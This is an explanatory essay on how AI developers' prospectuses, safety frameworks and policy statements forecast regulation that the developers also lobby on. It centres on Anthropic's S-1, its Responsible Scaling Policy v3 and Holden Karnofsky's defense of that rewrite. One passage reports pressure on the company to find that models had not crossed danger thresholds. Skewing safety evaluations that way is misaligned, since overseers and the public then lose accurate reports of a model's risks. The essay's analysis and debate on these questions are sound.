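# How AI developers plan for regulation that they also help to shape

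## What it means to treat future rules as fixed or as open to influence

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often put in writing what they expect governments to do about AI. Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft warn investors about coming laws in their annual reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and others publish policies for handling dangerous models, and some of the promises in them depend on what the rest of the industry does. Developers also write to governments about bills and proposed rules. They employ lobbyists, and some draft legislation or pay for election campaigns. So they are helping to write, or trying to stop, some of the laws they forecast.

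A forecast of AI regulation can account for developers' influence on the rules or leave it out. Forecasters rarely say which they have done, though the choice affects what readers can learn from the forecast.

### Exogenous and endogenous assumptions

Economists call something exogenous to a plan when outside forces determine it, and endogenous when the planner's own conduct helps determine it. Weather is exogenous to a farm. A farmer who hears that rain is coming can cut the hay early or buy crop insurance, but neither makes the rain less likely. For a supermarket chain that buys half of a region's milk, the price of milk is endogenous. Next year's price depends partly on how much the chain orders, so a forecast that left out those orders would be wrong.

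The distinction carries over to law. Planners at a developer make an exogenous assumption when they treat future rules as independent of anything the company does. They make an endogenous assumption when they treat those rules as partly the result of the company's own conduct. One way to tell the two apart is to vary the company's conduct and check whether the forecast should move with it. Take the sentence "We expect several states to require safety audits by 2028, so we will hire auditors in 2027." It rests on an exogenous assumption, because the hiring has no bearing on what the states will do. "If we publish audits now, states are more likely to require them of everyone" rests on an endogenous one. (Neither sentence comes from a real document.)

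A company can prepare for a rule without influencing it, as a farmer does by insuring crops against bad weather. It can also have influence without having control, much as a supermarket chain can affect the price of milk but cannot set it. A document's assumptions about a company's influence may not match the facts. The company's lawyers can describe a bill as something it cannot influence while its lobbyists work on the wording, and executives can imagine influence that they do not have.

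A common case falls between the farmer's rain and the supermarket's milk. One wheat farm's harvest does not move the world price of wheat, but the price falls if every grower plants a tenth more. Taking the price as given is therefore sensible for each grower but not for growers as a group.

Suppose each of twelve developers can spend $3 million to raise the chance that a legislature passes a rule by 2 percentage points, and the rule would be worth $100 million to each of them. A developer that acts alone gains 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, which is less than it spends. If all twelve act and their effects simply add up, the chance rises by 24 points, and each developer gains $24 million for its $3 million. Treating the rule as fixed may therefore make financial sense for each company, even though all twelve would be better off if they all acted.

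Simple addition overstates the developers' combined influence, and real developers do not all push in the same direction. If six push for the rule and six push against it, the chance of the rule stays where it started, even though each company moves it by 2 points. An unchanged law is therefore poor evidence that nobody influenced it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that have adopted a safety framework. A safety framework is a published policy on which safeguards a developer will apply as its models grow more dangerous. Twelve companies can watch one another and coordinate in a way that the world's wheat growers cannot, and each of the largest may account for a good part of any effect they have together.

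Williams and Freund also describe a disagreement involving this intermediate case. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its main reason was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, so a company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, remarked that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely." Taken by itself, that remark is a forecast like the farmer's. Williams and Freund agreed that the collective problem is real, but argued that if only strong regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for such regulation. They acknowledged that the company had taken some steps in that direction and that the politics were difficult.

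### Three kinds of document

Developers express their expectations about regulation mainly in securities filings, safety frameworks, and policy statements or submissions to governments. These documents have different readers and legal settings, which affect their wording considerably.

A company that offers its shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1, followed by annual and quarterly reports. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K covers the risk factors, the passages that warn investors of what could harm the company. The rule, as reprinted by the National Law Review, requires a discussion of the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. In 2020 the SEC replaced the earlier standard of "most significant" factors, hoping companies would write about their own circumstances and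 cut generic warnings. According to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, the discussion must be in plain English, and in a registration statement it must come right after the summary or, if there is none, after the cover page or pricing information. *Risk Factors*, the law firm Cooley's drafting guide for Form S-1, identifies the audience as potential investors.

Risk factors also serve to protect the company in court. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains, American courts have long held that a projection "bespeaks caution" when a suitable warning accompanies it, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 added a safe harbor for forecasts that carry cautionary language. The Act's protection does not extend to initial public offerings, so a company going public has to rely on the courts' older principle. If a new AI law later cuts into profits, shareholders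 will find it hard to claim that the company hid the danger.

Item 105 requires a company to disclose the dangers it faces but not its plans for dealing with them. A lawyer who drafts risk factors therefore has good reason to list every law that might hurt the company, but little reason to add that the company hopes to soften or block those laws. When a filing presents regulation as something that may happen to the company, this legal requirement explains much of the wording, so the passage is weak evidence of what the executives believe about their own influence.

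Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, the safeguards each level required, and procedures such as appointing an officer to oversee compliance. Its audience was the public, governments, competitors and the company's own staff. Such a framework commits a company, more or less firmly, to future conduct, so its authors have to take some view of what competitors and governments will do. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

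California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. The risk of a penalty gives company lawyers a reason to promise less, and gives companies a reason to keep the legal document separate from their statement of policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties.

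Policy statements and submissions are written to persuade officials and legislators, and often journalists too. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, and companies use this process heavily. Hardly anyone would write such a comment without believing that the rule could still change, so the comments treat future rules as open to influence. A writer may still present some outcome as inevitable to help the argument, for instance by warning that conflicting state laws are bound to multiply unless Congress acts.

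A company can treat a bill as fixed in a filing and as open to change in a letter to a committee without lying in either. Comparing the same kind of document across companies, or successive versions of one document, gives firmer evidence than comparing a filing with a letter.

### How a company can affect a rule

Lobbying is the most familiar channel, in which company staff or hired lobbyists meet legislators and officials to argue for or against a measure. American federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing their clients, the issues and the sums involved, but not what they said. Researchers can therefore measure how much companies lobby far more easily than they can find out what the lobbyists argued.

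Campaign money affects who holds office. A corporation may not give directly to a candidate for Congress, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 it may spend without limit on advertising independent of the candidate. Even without any advertisements, legislators may change their position because they fear that a well-funded group will oppose them.

A company can also draft legislation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. The two bills differ, for example, on who could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce do so on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, under a final order that lapses after 90 days unless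 the Secretary makes a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs announced that the company would revise the draft's language on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

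Developers also influence rules less visibly, through their expertise. They know more about their models than any legislature does, since they run most of the tests and hold the records of what went wrong. Officials have to ask them for information to write workable rules, and the answers can be accurate but selective. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act foresaw a related problem with the outside organizations that would assess the largest developers, so the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether those organizations are independent of the AI industry.

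Companies can also change the law by setting practices that legislators later copy. Williams and Freund describe developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could continue to influence the rules this way after enactment, because their frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted "industry approaches" and "best practices," which developers do much to establish. Companies can have this influence without lobbying, and perhaps without intending to. A company that publishes a thin policy, or none, also affects what lawmakers come to see as normal.

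Finally, a company can threaten to withdraw a product from a place whose rules it dislikes. The threat's force depends on how many people would miss the product and whether lawmakers believe the company would leave, not on whether anyone is convinced that the rule is bad. A threat to leave a large American state is hard to believe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) assumes that developers will operate in California, New York and Illinois, and concludes that the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard in practice.

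Several of these channels stay open after a bill passes, because agencies go on to write detailed rules and adjust thresholds. Influence can make rules stricter or looser, and it counts as regulatory capture only when it serves the industry at the public's expense.

### The laws and bills as of December 2026

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

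California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced, or "frontier," models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, closely follows SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

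Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first of these state laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet those duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models.

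The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and it would bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Its sponsors had SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in mind. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), Democrats are set to hold both chambers.

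## What developers' documents say about future regulation

Developers comment on laws like these in prospectuses, safety frameworks and policy statements, and they give different accounts of why the laws might change. The same four questions, put to each document, make those accounts comparable:

1. Who causes the change in the rules?
2. Does the company mention its own influence on them?
3. If so, does it do so in the same passage as the forecast?
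4. Does any decision of the company depend on how the rules turn out, or on its efforts to change them?

A prospectus can run to hundreds of pages, so the placement of a remark matters. An investor who reads about a possible new law may never connect it with a mention of lobbying eighty pages later. A company's decisions also matter, because it can admit that it lobbies and still plan as though the lobbying had no effect.

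Five of the ten documents compared here come from Anthropic. The most recent is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's safety framework, which it rewrote in February. Alongside it, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety and policy work. Anthropic also posted an explanation of how it would comply with California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The fifth document is the overview of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces two sets of proposals for governments.

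The other five documents come from Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) are counterparts to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The remaining three are annual reports in which Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft describe the risks of AI regulation. These reports cover 2024 for Alphabet and Meta, and the year to June 2024 for Microsoft.

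All ten documents are public, and companies vet them before release. Internal forecasts, board papers and lobbying strategies stay private. A "no" in the table therefore means only that the company left its influence on regulation out of the document. Its executives may have estimated that influence privately.

| Document | Who changes the rules | Own influence mentioned? | In the same passage? | Company decisions that depend on it |
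|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Form S-1 | Policymakers, some of them reacting to Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Most measures for pacing AI development |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Regulators or other outside bodies, with Anthropic urging them on | Yes | Yes | Which safeguards it promises |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | Policymakers whom Anthropic hopes to persuade | Yes | Yes | Its own policy work |
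| Anthropic, post on SB 53 | California | Yes, an endorsement | Yes | Publishing a compliance framework |
| Anthropic, overview of policy proposals | Governments | Yes, the proposals themselves | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, clause on other developers | No forecast of rules | No | No | None tied to rules; safeguards can change with competitors' conduct |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, passage on industry adoption | No forecast of rules | No | No | None tied to rules; safeguards can depend on competitors' conduct |
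| Alphabet, annual report, AI passages | Legislators and regulators | No | No | None |
| Meta, annual report, AI passages | Legislators and regulators | No | No | None |
| Microsoft, annual report, AI passages | Legislators and regulators | No | No | None |

### Anthropic's prospectus

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI companies should have to produce a second prospectus for the public.

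*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes at length from Anthropic's unusually direct statements to investors about politics. Anthropic says that it has taken part in political processes, "including through contributions, advocacy, or support of political organizations," and that it will probably continue. Its executives have also spoken publicly about AI policy and may do so again.

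Anthropic has argued for regulation that could raise its compliance costs, limit what it can develop or sell, and slow its growth relative to competitors. It wants industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI research, so that AI systems' abilities do not advance faster than the work of making them safe. It warns that these standards, if adopted, would apply to Anthropic too and could affect when it releases new models.

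These passages treat future regulation as partly a result of Anthropic's own actions. Anthropic campaigns for a rule, lawmakers may adopt it, and the rule may then cost Anthropic money. Anthropic describes all three steps in one passage, including the campaign, without which the forecast would be incomplete.

However, the filing does not indicate how much difference the campaign makes. Anthropic writes, "There is no assurance that policymakers will adopt the approaches we support." Investors learn from this only that Anthropic does not control the outcome, which they would already have assumed. A company could write the same sentence whether it thought its chance of getting its favoured law was 5% or 80%. Lawyers add such wording to all kinds of forecasts as legal protection.

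Anthropic also warns that advocating its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists the forms this could take, drawing partly on reports in *Politico* and *Axios*. Officials might open investigations, enforce rules against Anthropic but not against rivals in a similar position, or treat it worse in government contracts or in decisions on visas for its staff.

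Anthropic already had some experience of this. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had rejected a condition that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. As Nolan recounts, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, violating its right to free speech, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. The government's motive is still disputed in court, but on either account officials were responding to something Anthropic had done.

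Campaigning for a safety standard could change the law for every developer, while a hostile official who singles out Anthropic changes only how the government treats that company. The second kind of influence is easier to see in the filing because it has already led to lawsuits and lost business. But it is poor evidence of power over legislation, since a company can be prominent enough to attract retaliation and still fail to get a single clause into a bill.

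Developers can influence regulation without lobbying, by publishing safety information. In a passage that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic writes that regulators have used its published safety information as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could use it to impose stricter requirements on Anthropic than on less transparent competitors. A developer that publishes a frank account of what its models can do gives officials material for a rule. If Anthropic believes its own warning, it ought to consider the effect on regulation when deciding what to publish.

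Other parts of the filing treat regulation more as something outside Anthropic's control. Stanciuc mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls from the Commerce Department, a White House framework for checking models before release, and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. In her account, Anthropic presents these as pending matters and does not trace them to its advocacy. That may be accurate, since antitrust officials, for example, could take an interest in the deals whatever Anthropic thinks about AI safety. But because the filing treats some regulation as external and some as influenced by Anthropic, an investor has to check each warning separately.

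The law probably explains some of this candour. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible after it has happened. Anthropic filed months after its public quarrel with the administration began, so its lawyers could hardly have called political backlash a remote possibility. They wrote that the company's positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract," criticism from powerful politicians.

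Anthropic does not promise investors that it will change its advocacy. Lansing infers that the company weighed the political risk of this advocacy and decided it was worth taking. That is plausible, since Anthropic says in the filing that it expects to continue the advocacy, but the passages do not describe the company weighing the risks against the benefits, or give figures for either.

The filing links rules to a business decision most clearly where it discusses "Pacing the Frontier", a set of measures meant to keep AI development from running ahead of safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as committing Anthropic to only one of these measures on its own, the embedding of evaluators. The rest would have to cover the whole industry. On this reading, how fast Anthropic develops its models would depend partly on whether governments or competitors agree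 to common limits. Because Anthropic is campaigning for such limits, treating them purely as an outside event would misdescribe its plan.

### Anthropic's safety framework

The Responsible Scaling Policy makes the same division in more detail. Version 3.0 contains a table listing abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, Anthropic's plans for addressing each one, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

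One row of the table concerns AI that could, for example, help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more of the ways people might misuse a model for this. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe, whether through ordinary use or theft. It thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

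Anthropic explains the division by citing a collective action problem, but its critics dispute whether that justified the rewrite. Anthropic also says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups and lobbying for policy, so it does not treat regulation as fixed. Under the regulation it has in mind, outside bodies would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic thinks national governments that took on this job should coordinate their standards so that countries do not compete by lowering them.

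Some of the policy's safeguards depend on regulation. For AI that can automate research, the recommended security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not subject to "a credible industry-wide safety regime." Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A law that covered every major competitor could therefore reduce the security that each of them needs. Anthropic is trying to change the rules that affect which safeguard is right in this case.

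The policy's treatment of marginal risk comes closest to combining a forecast with an account of the company's influence. Every few months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. In it, Anthropic may justify continuing partly by arguing that other developers' models would create most of the danger anyway. If it makes this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, version 3.0 requires it to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and "encourage appropriate regulatory action," including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

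A company that defends itself by pointing to the risk other developers create should also explain what it has done to reduce that risk, including through advocacy. To use invented numbers, suppose that other developers' models create a 2% chance of catastrophe over some period, and that Anthropic's models raise it to 2.1%. An analysis of marginal risk compares the extra 0.1 percentage points with the benefits of continuing and takes the 2% as given. But if Anthropic could help bring about a law that cut the other developers' share by a tenth, it would remove 0.2 points, twice what it would remove by shutting down.

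Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. The word "unavoidably" implies that these risks are outside Anthropic's influence. Yet a few lines away, the company commits to reporting on its efforts to get regulators to reduce the same risks, which would be pointless if they were unavoidable. Perhaps Anthropic meant only that it could not avoid them by changing its own models. The two passages would then be consistent, though stating this explicitly would make the definition clearer.

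The reporting duty is narrow. Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether it is relying on marginal risk. If it concludes that its models are safe enough in absolute terms, the duty never arises. When the duty does arise, Anthropic must describe its advocacy, but it doesn't have to do any particular amount or estimate the effect. The clause also doesn't require an account of efforts to weaken or block a bill. Anthropic could list the safety laws it endorsed and leave out the amendments it sought, on the ground that it did not consider the original rules "appropriate."

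The policy partly compensates with a stricter approval process. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk, which treats other developers' conduct as given, plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to the S-1, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But the approvers do not have to find that Anthropic's advocacy was adequate before they let development continue.

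In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes further commitments that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

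A law could set off one of the triggers in the appendix, although legislation is not itself listed as one. A well-enforced law that required every leading developer to make a strong safety argument could put all of Anthropic's competitors in the position that the second commitment describes. Anthropic would then have to match them or wait. The company could therefore make its own conditional promise binding by campaigning successfully for such a law, or leave it without effect by campaigning weakly or for a weak law. The policy does not state this connection.

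Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Its website summaries of the first three revisions include no change to the duty to report advocacy (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and its table of contents still lists the appendix on competitors.

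### Anthropic's policy goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (keeping models from causing harm of their own accord) and policy. In policy, Anthropic aims to lay out and advocate "a tangible path for policymakers" to manage AI risks across the industry and around the world. One of its early goals was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder," a set of requirements that become stricter as the risks grow.

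Anthropic calls the goals in the roadmap ambitious but achievable and promises to grade its progress in public, though the goals are not firm commitments. Such goals work well for engineering, where the company controls most of what determines success. In policy, it can publish a proposal on schedule and have every legislature ignore it. If Anthropic graded itself on publication alone, it could report full marks for policy work that changed nothing. If it graded itself on whether a law passed, the result could depend on events outside its control, such as an election or a scandal. A fairer test would use intermediate results that outsiders can check, such as whether a legislator introduced a bill based on the proposals or whether an amendment survived a committee vote.

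The overview of Anthropic's policy proposals recommends rules, so it has less need to forecast them. Its proposed framework for advanced AI ranges from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block dangerous deployments. A separate framework covers workers and the economy. Such a document is meant to influence regulation, so the table's "yes" in that row is close to automatic.

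The post on SB 53 is a better test because Anthropic had to write as both a company subject to the law and a supporter of it. Anthropic announced its plans for complying with the law, which would soon bind it, and noted in the same passage that it had endorsed the law. It also mentioned its longstanding advocacy for a federal framework. But an endorsement is a weak form of influence to admit to, since a company can endorse a bill at the end of the process without having affected the text. Judging Anthropic's effect on SB 53 would require knowing what it asked for while legislators were still writing the bill.

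### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reason about competitors much as Anthropic does, but regulation has a smaller role in their frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

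That last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's clause on marginal risk, which sets no such minimum. OpenAI's clause, however, does not require the company to report on its advocacy. Under the clause, OpenAI responds to a reckless competitor by adjusting its own safeguards and explaining why. The responses do not include pressing for a law that would bind the competitor, although OpenAI lobbies on AI legislation and could pursue one. The clause thus treats the competitor's behavior as outside OpenAI's influence, even where a rule might change it.

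Google DeepMind went a little further in making its conduct depend on what other developers did. In its February 2025 framework, which it revised that September, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry. It argued that these would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The company also aimed to share information with governments if one of its models reached a dangerous level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Officials could well base new rules on that information, but Google DeepMind presented the sharing as a safety measure and did not discuss its effect on regulation.

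Anthropic's S-1 differs most sharply from the annual reports of the three large public companies. Meta told investors that it could not predict all the risks of using AI, and that changes in the law might limit its ability to develop AI or expose it to liability. Microsoft listed proposed AI legislation, such as the European Union's, among the possible sources of liability if its AI systems failed. Alphabet warned that laws on developing and using AI could lead to penalties. In these passages, the companies described how rules made by legislators and regulators could affect them, but did not mention that they lobby on such laws.

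The reports are more than a year and a half older than Anthropic's filing, and AI became a much larger political issue in the meantime, so timing may explain some of the difference. The companies are also very different. Anthropic sells little besides AI, while for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, AI regulation was one legal concern among many, alongside antitrust, privacy and rules on online content.

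Securities law could also explain the contrast between the two companies' filings. It gives lawyers little reason to disclose lobbying for lighter rules, but more reason to disclose lobbying for stricter ones, which could cost investors money if it succeeds. Anthropic's lawyers thus had a reason to disclose its advocacy that Meta's lawyers did not have. Their filings would differ in this way even if both companies had the same influence over legislation and both knew it.

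Anthropic's filing fits this explanation. The passages that Lansing reproduces describe the company's support for rules that might burden it, but not its efforts to make rules lighter. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 before it endorsed the weaker SB 53. Anthropic softened its position on SB 1047 after legislators amended the bill. Its opposition posed little risk to investors, so a lawyer had little reason to include it in a list of risks. Someone studying Anthropic's influence on AI law would want to know about both its support for rules and its efforts to lighten them.

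## The view that rules are beyond one company's control

A developer's planners may leave the company's influence on regulation out of a forecast because they think it is too small to matter. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, defended a version of this judgment in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the company released version 3.0 of the framework. Writing for himself, he regretted the political environment but took it "as a given," and on that basis he was enthusiastic about the new policy.

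### Karnofsky's defense

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of such policies. One aim was to make regulation easier, since lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard that major developers already use or endorse. He did not know how willing lawmakers would be to pass and enforce rules. If they were very willing, companies' voluntary practices would serve as a minimum for the law, and if not, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

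Hopes for regulation were high in 2023. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had recently begun to warn the public about catastrophic risks, and Britain was about to host a summit at which King Charles would compare AI to the discovery of fire. Karnofsky remarks that anyone who extrapolated from the trend that year would have expected a very different 2026. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that governments had come to favor competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had not yet made much progress in the US federal government.

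Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably could not have created the missing political will by stopping work on its own, because of what he calls the "grey zone." This is the period, which may be long, between when a company can no longer show that a model's risks are low and when it can show that they are high. Anthropic entered this zone for chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and switched on stronger safeguards. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic explained that its models pass most of the quick tests, while laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

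The old policy implied a pause at the first point. Lawmakers would have heard that a company had stopped because it could not rule out a disaster, but the company would have had no proof of the danger to show them. Karnofsky expected such a pause to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors found it easier to raise money and hire. He added that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes that everybody stop.

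Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off if both held back. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. Promising restraint does little to persuade a competitor that would rather race.

The old policy also caused a problem inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in that. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed those thresholds, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

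Karnofsky treated lawmakers' willingness to slow AI down as outside a company's control, but he thought developers could add to the list of safeguards that lawmakers would consider requiring. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safeguard is feasible without holding the industry back, and a company can settle that question by using it. He also wanted the policy to keep its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, so that they would be ready if political will surged.

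### The planner's boundary

Scenario planners make a similar distinction. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965), the social scientists Fred Emery and Eric Trist separated an organization's own dealings with its surroundings from the ways parts of those surroundings affect one another. For example, a shopkeeper bargains with suppliers but has no part in the currency crisis that raises their prices. Kees van der Heijden, who had worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, made a related distinction central to his book *Scenarios* (1996). He distinguished the transactional environment, in which an organization is a significant player, from the contextual environment, which affects the organization but which it can do little or nothing to influence.

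Planners write scenarios about the contextual environment and then test the organization's strategy against each one. The organization's own moves belong in the strategy, because if they were in the scenarios, a manager could make a weak plan look sound by describing a future in which the organization gets its way.

Much of AI politics belongs in the contextual environment, which a developer cannot control. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, as a result of an election that no developer decided. Decisions by foreign governments belong there too. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a detailed plan for managing advanced AI that depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, which a developer can recommend but not sign.

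Anthropic's earlier policy shows the danger of counting on political success. Anthropic expected that a single company would find the safeguards for the most capable models difficult or impossible to achieve. By its own account, it hoped that by the time they were needed "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help. That help did not come, and the company faced the prospect of security requirements like RAND's highest level, which RAND described as "currently not possible" and likely to need assistance from the national security community. A plan that allowed for unhelpful governments would have specified from the start what Anthropic would do alone, as version 3.0 now does.

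But Emery and Trist also gave a reason to doubt that the boundary is sharp. They argued that large organizations can act so persistently and strongly that they set off changes in their environment. They compared this to soldiers marching in step across a bridge. A dozen developers acting at once could have a similar effect on AI politics.

Regulation is also too broad to classify as entirely within or beyond a company's influence. One developer cannot choose which party controls the Senate, but it may well get a clause into a bill. A planner who assigns both to the contextual environment will prepare properly for the election but neglect the chance to shape the bill.

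### Whether political will is a given

Karnofsky's critics argued against this boundary in the comments on his post at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter drafted a public confession for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In it, Amodei would admit that political will is "not a totally exogenous oh-well thing" and that developers have a responsibility to build it. He would also apologize for earlier essays that made a pause in AI development look unserious, and say that a pause is possible and desirable. The commenter called this version deliberately cartoonish.

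A second commenter, aysja, accused Karnofsky of fatalism. Aysja argued that his case depended on a race to build powerful AI being inevitable, but that he hardly examined whether it was, and that he did not discuss what Anthropic had done to produce the politics it now found so discouraging. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe a race was inevitable, and that Anthropic might be able to make one less likely. He wrote that what would work depended heavily on circumstances, and that other measures could also reduce the risk, perhaps by more than slowing down would.

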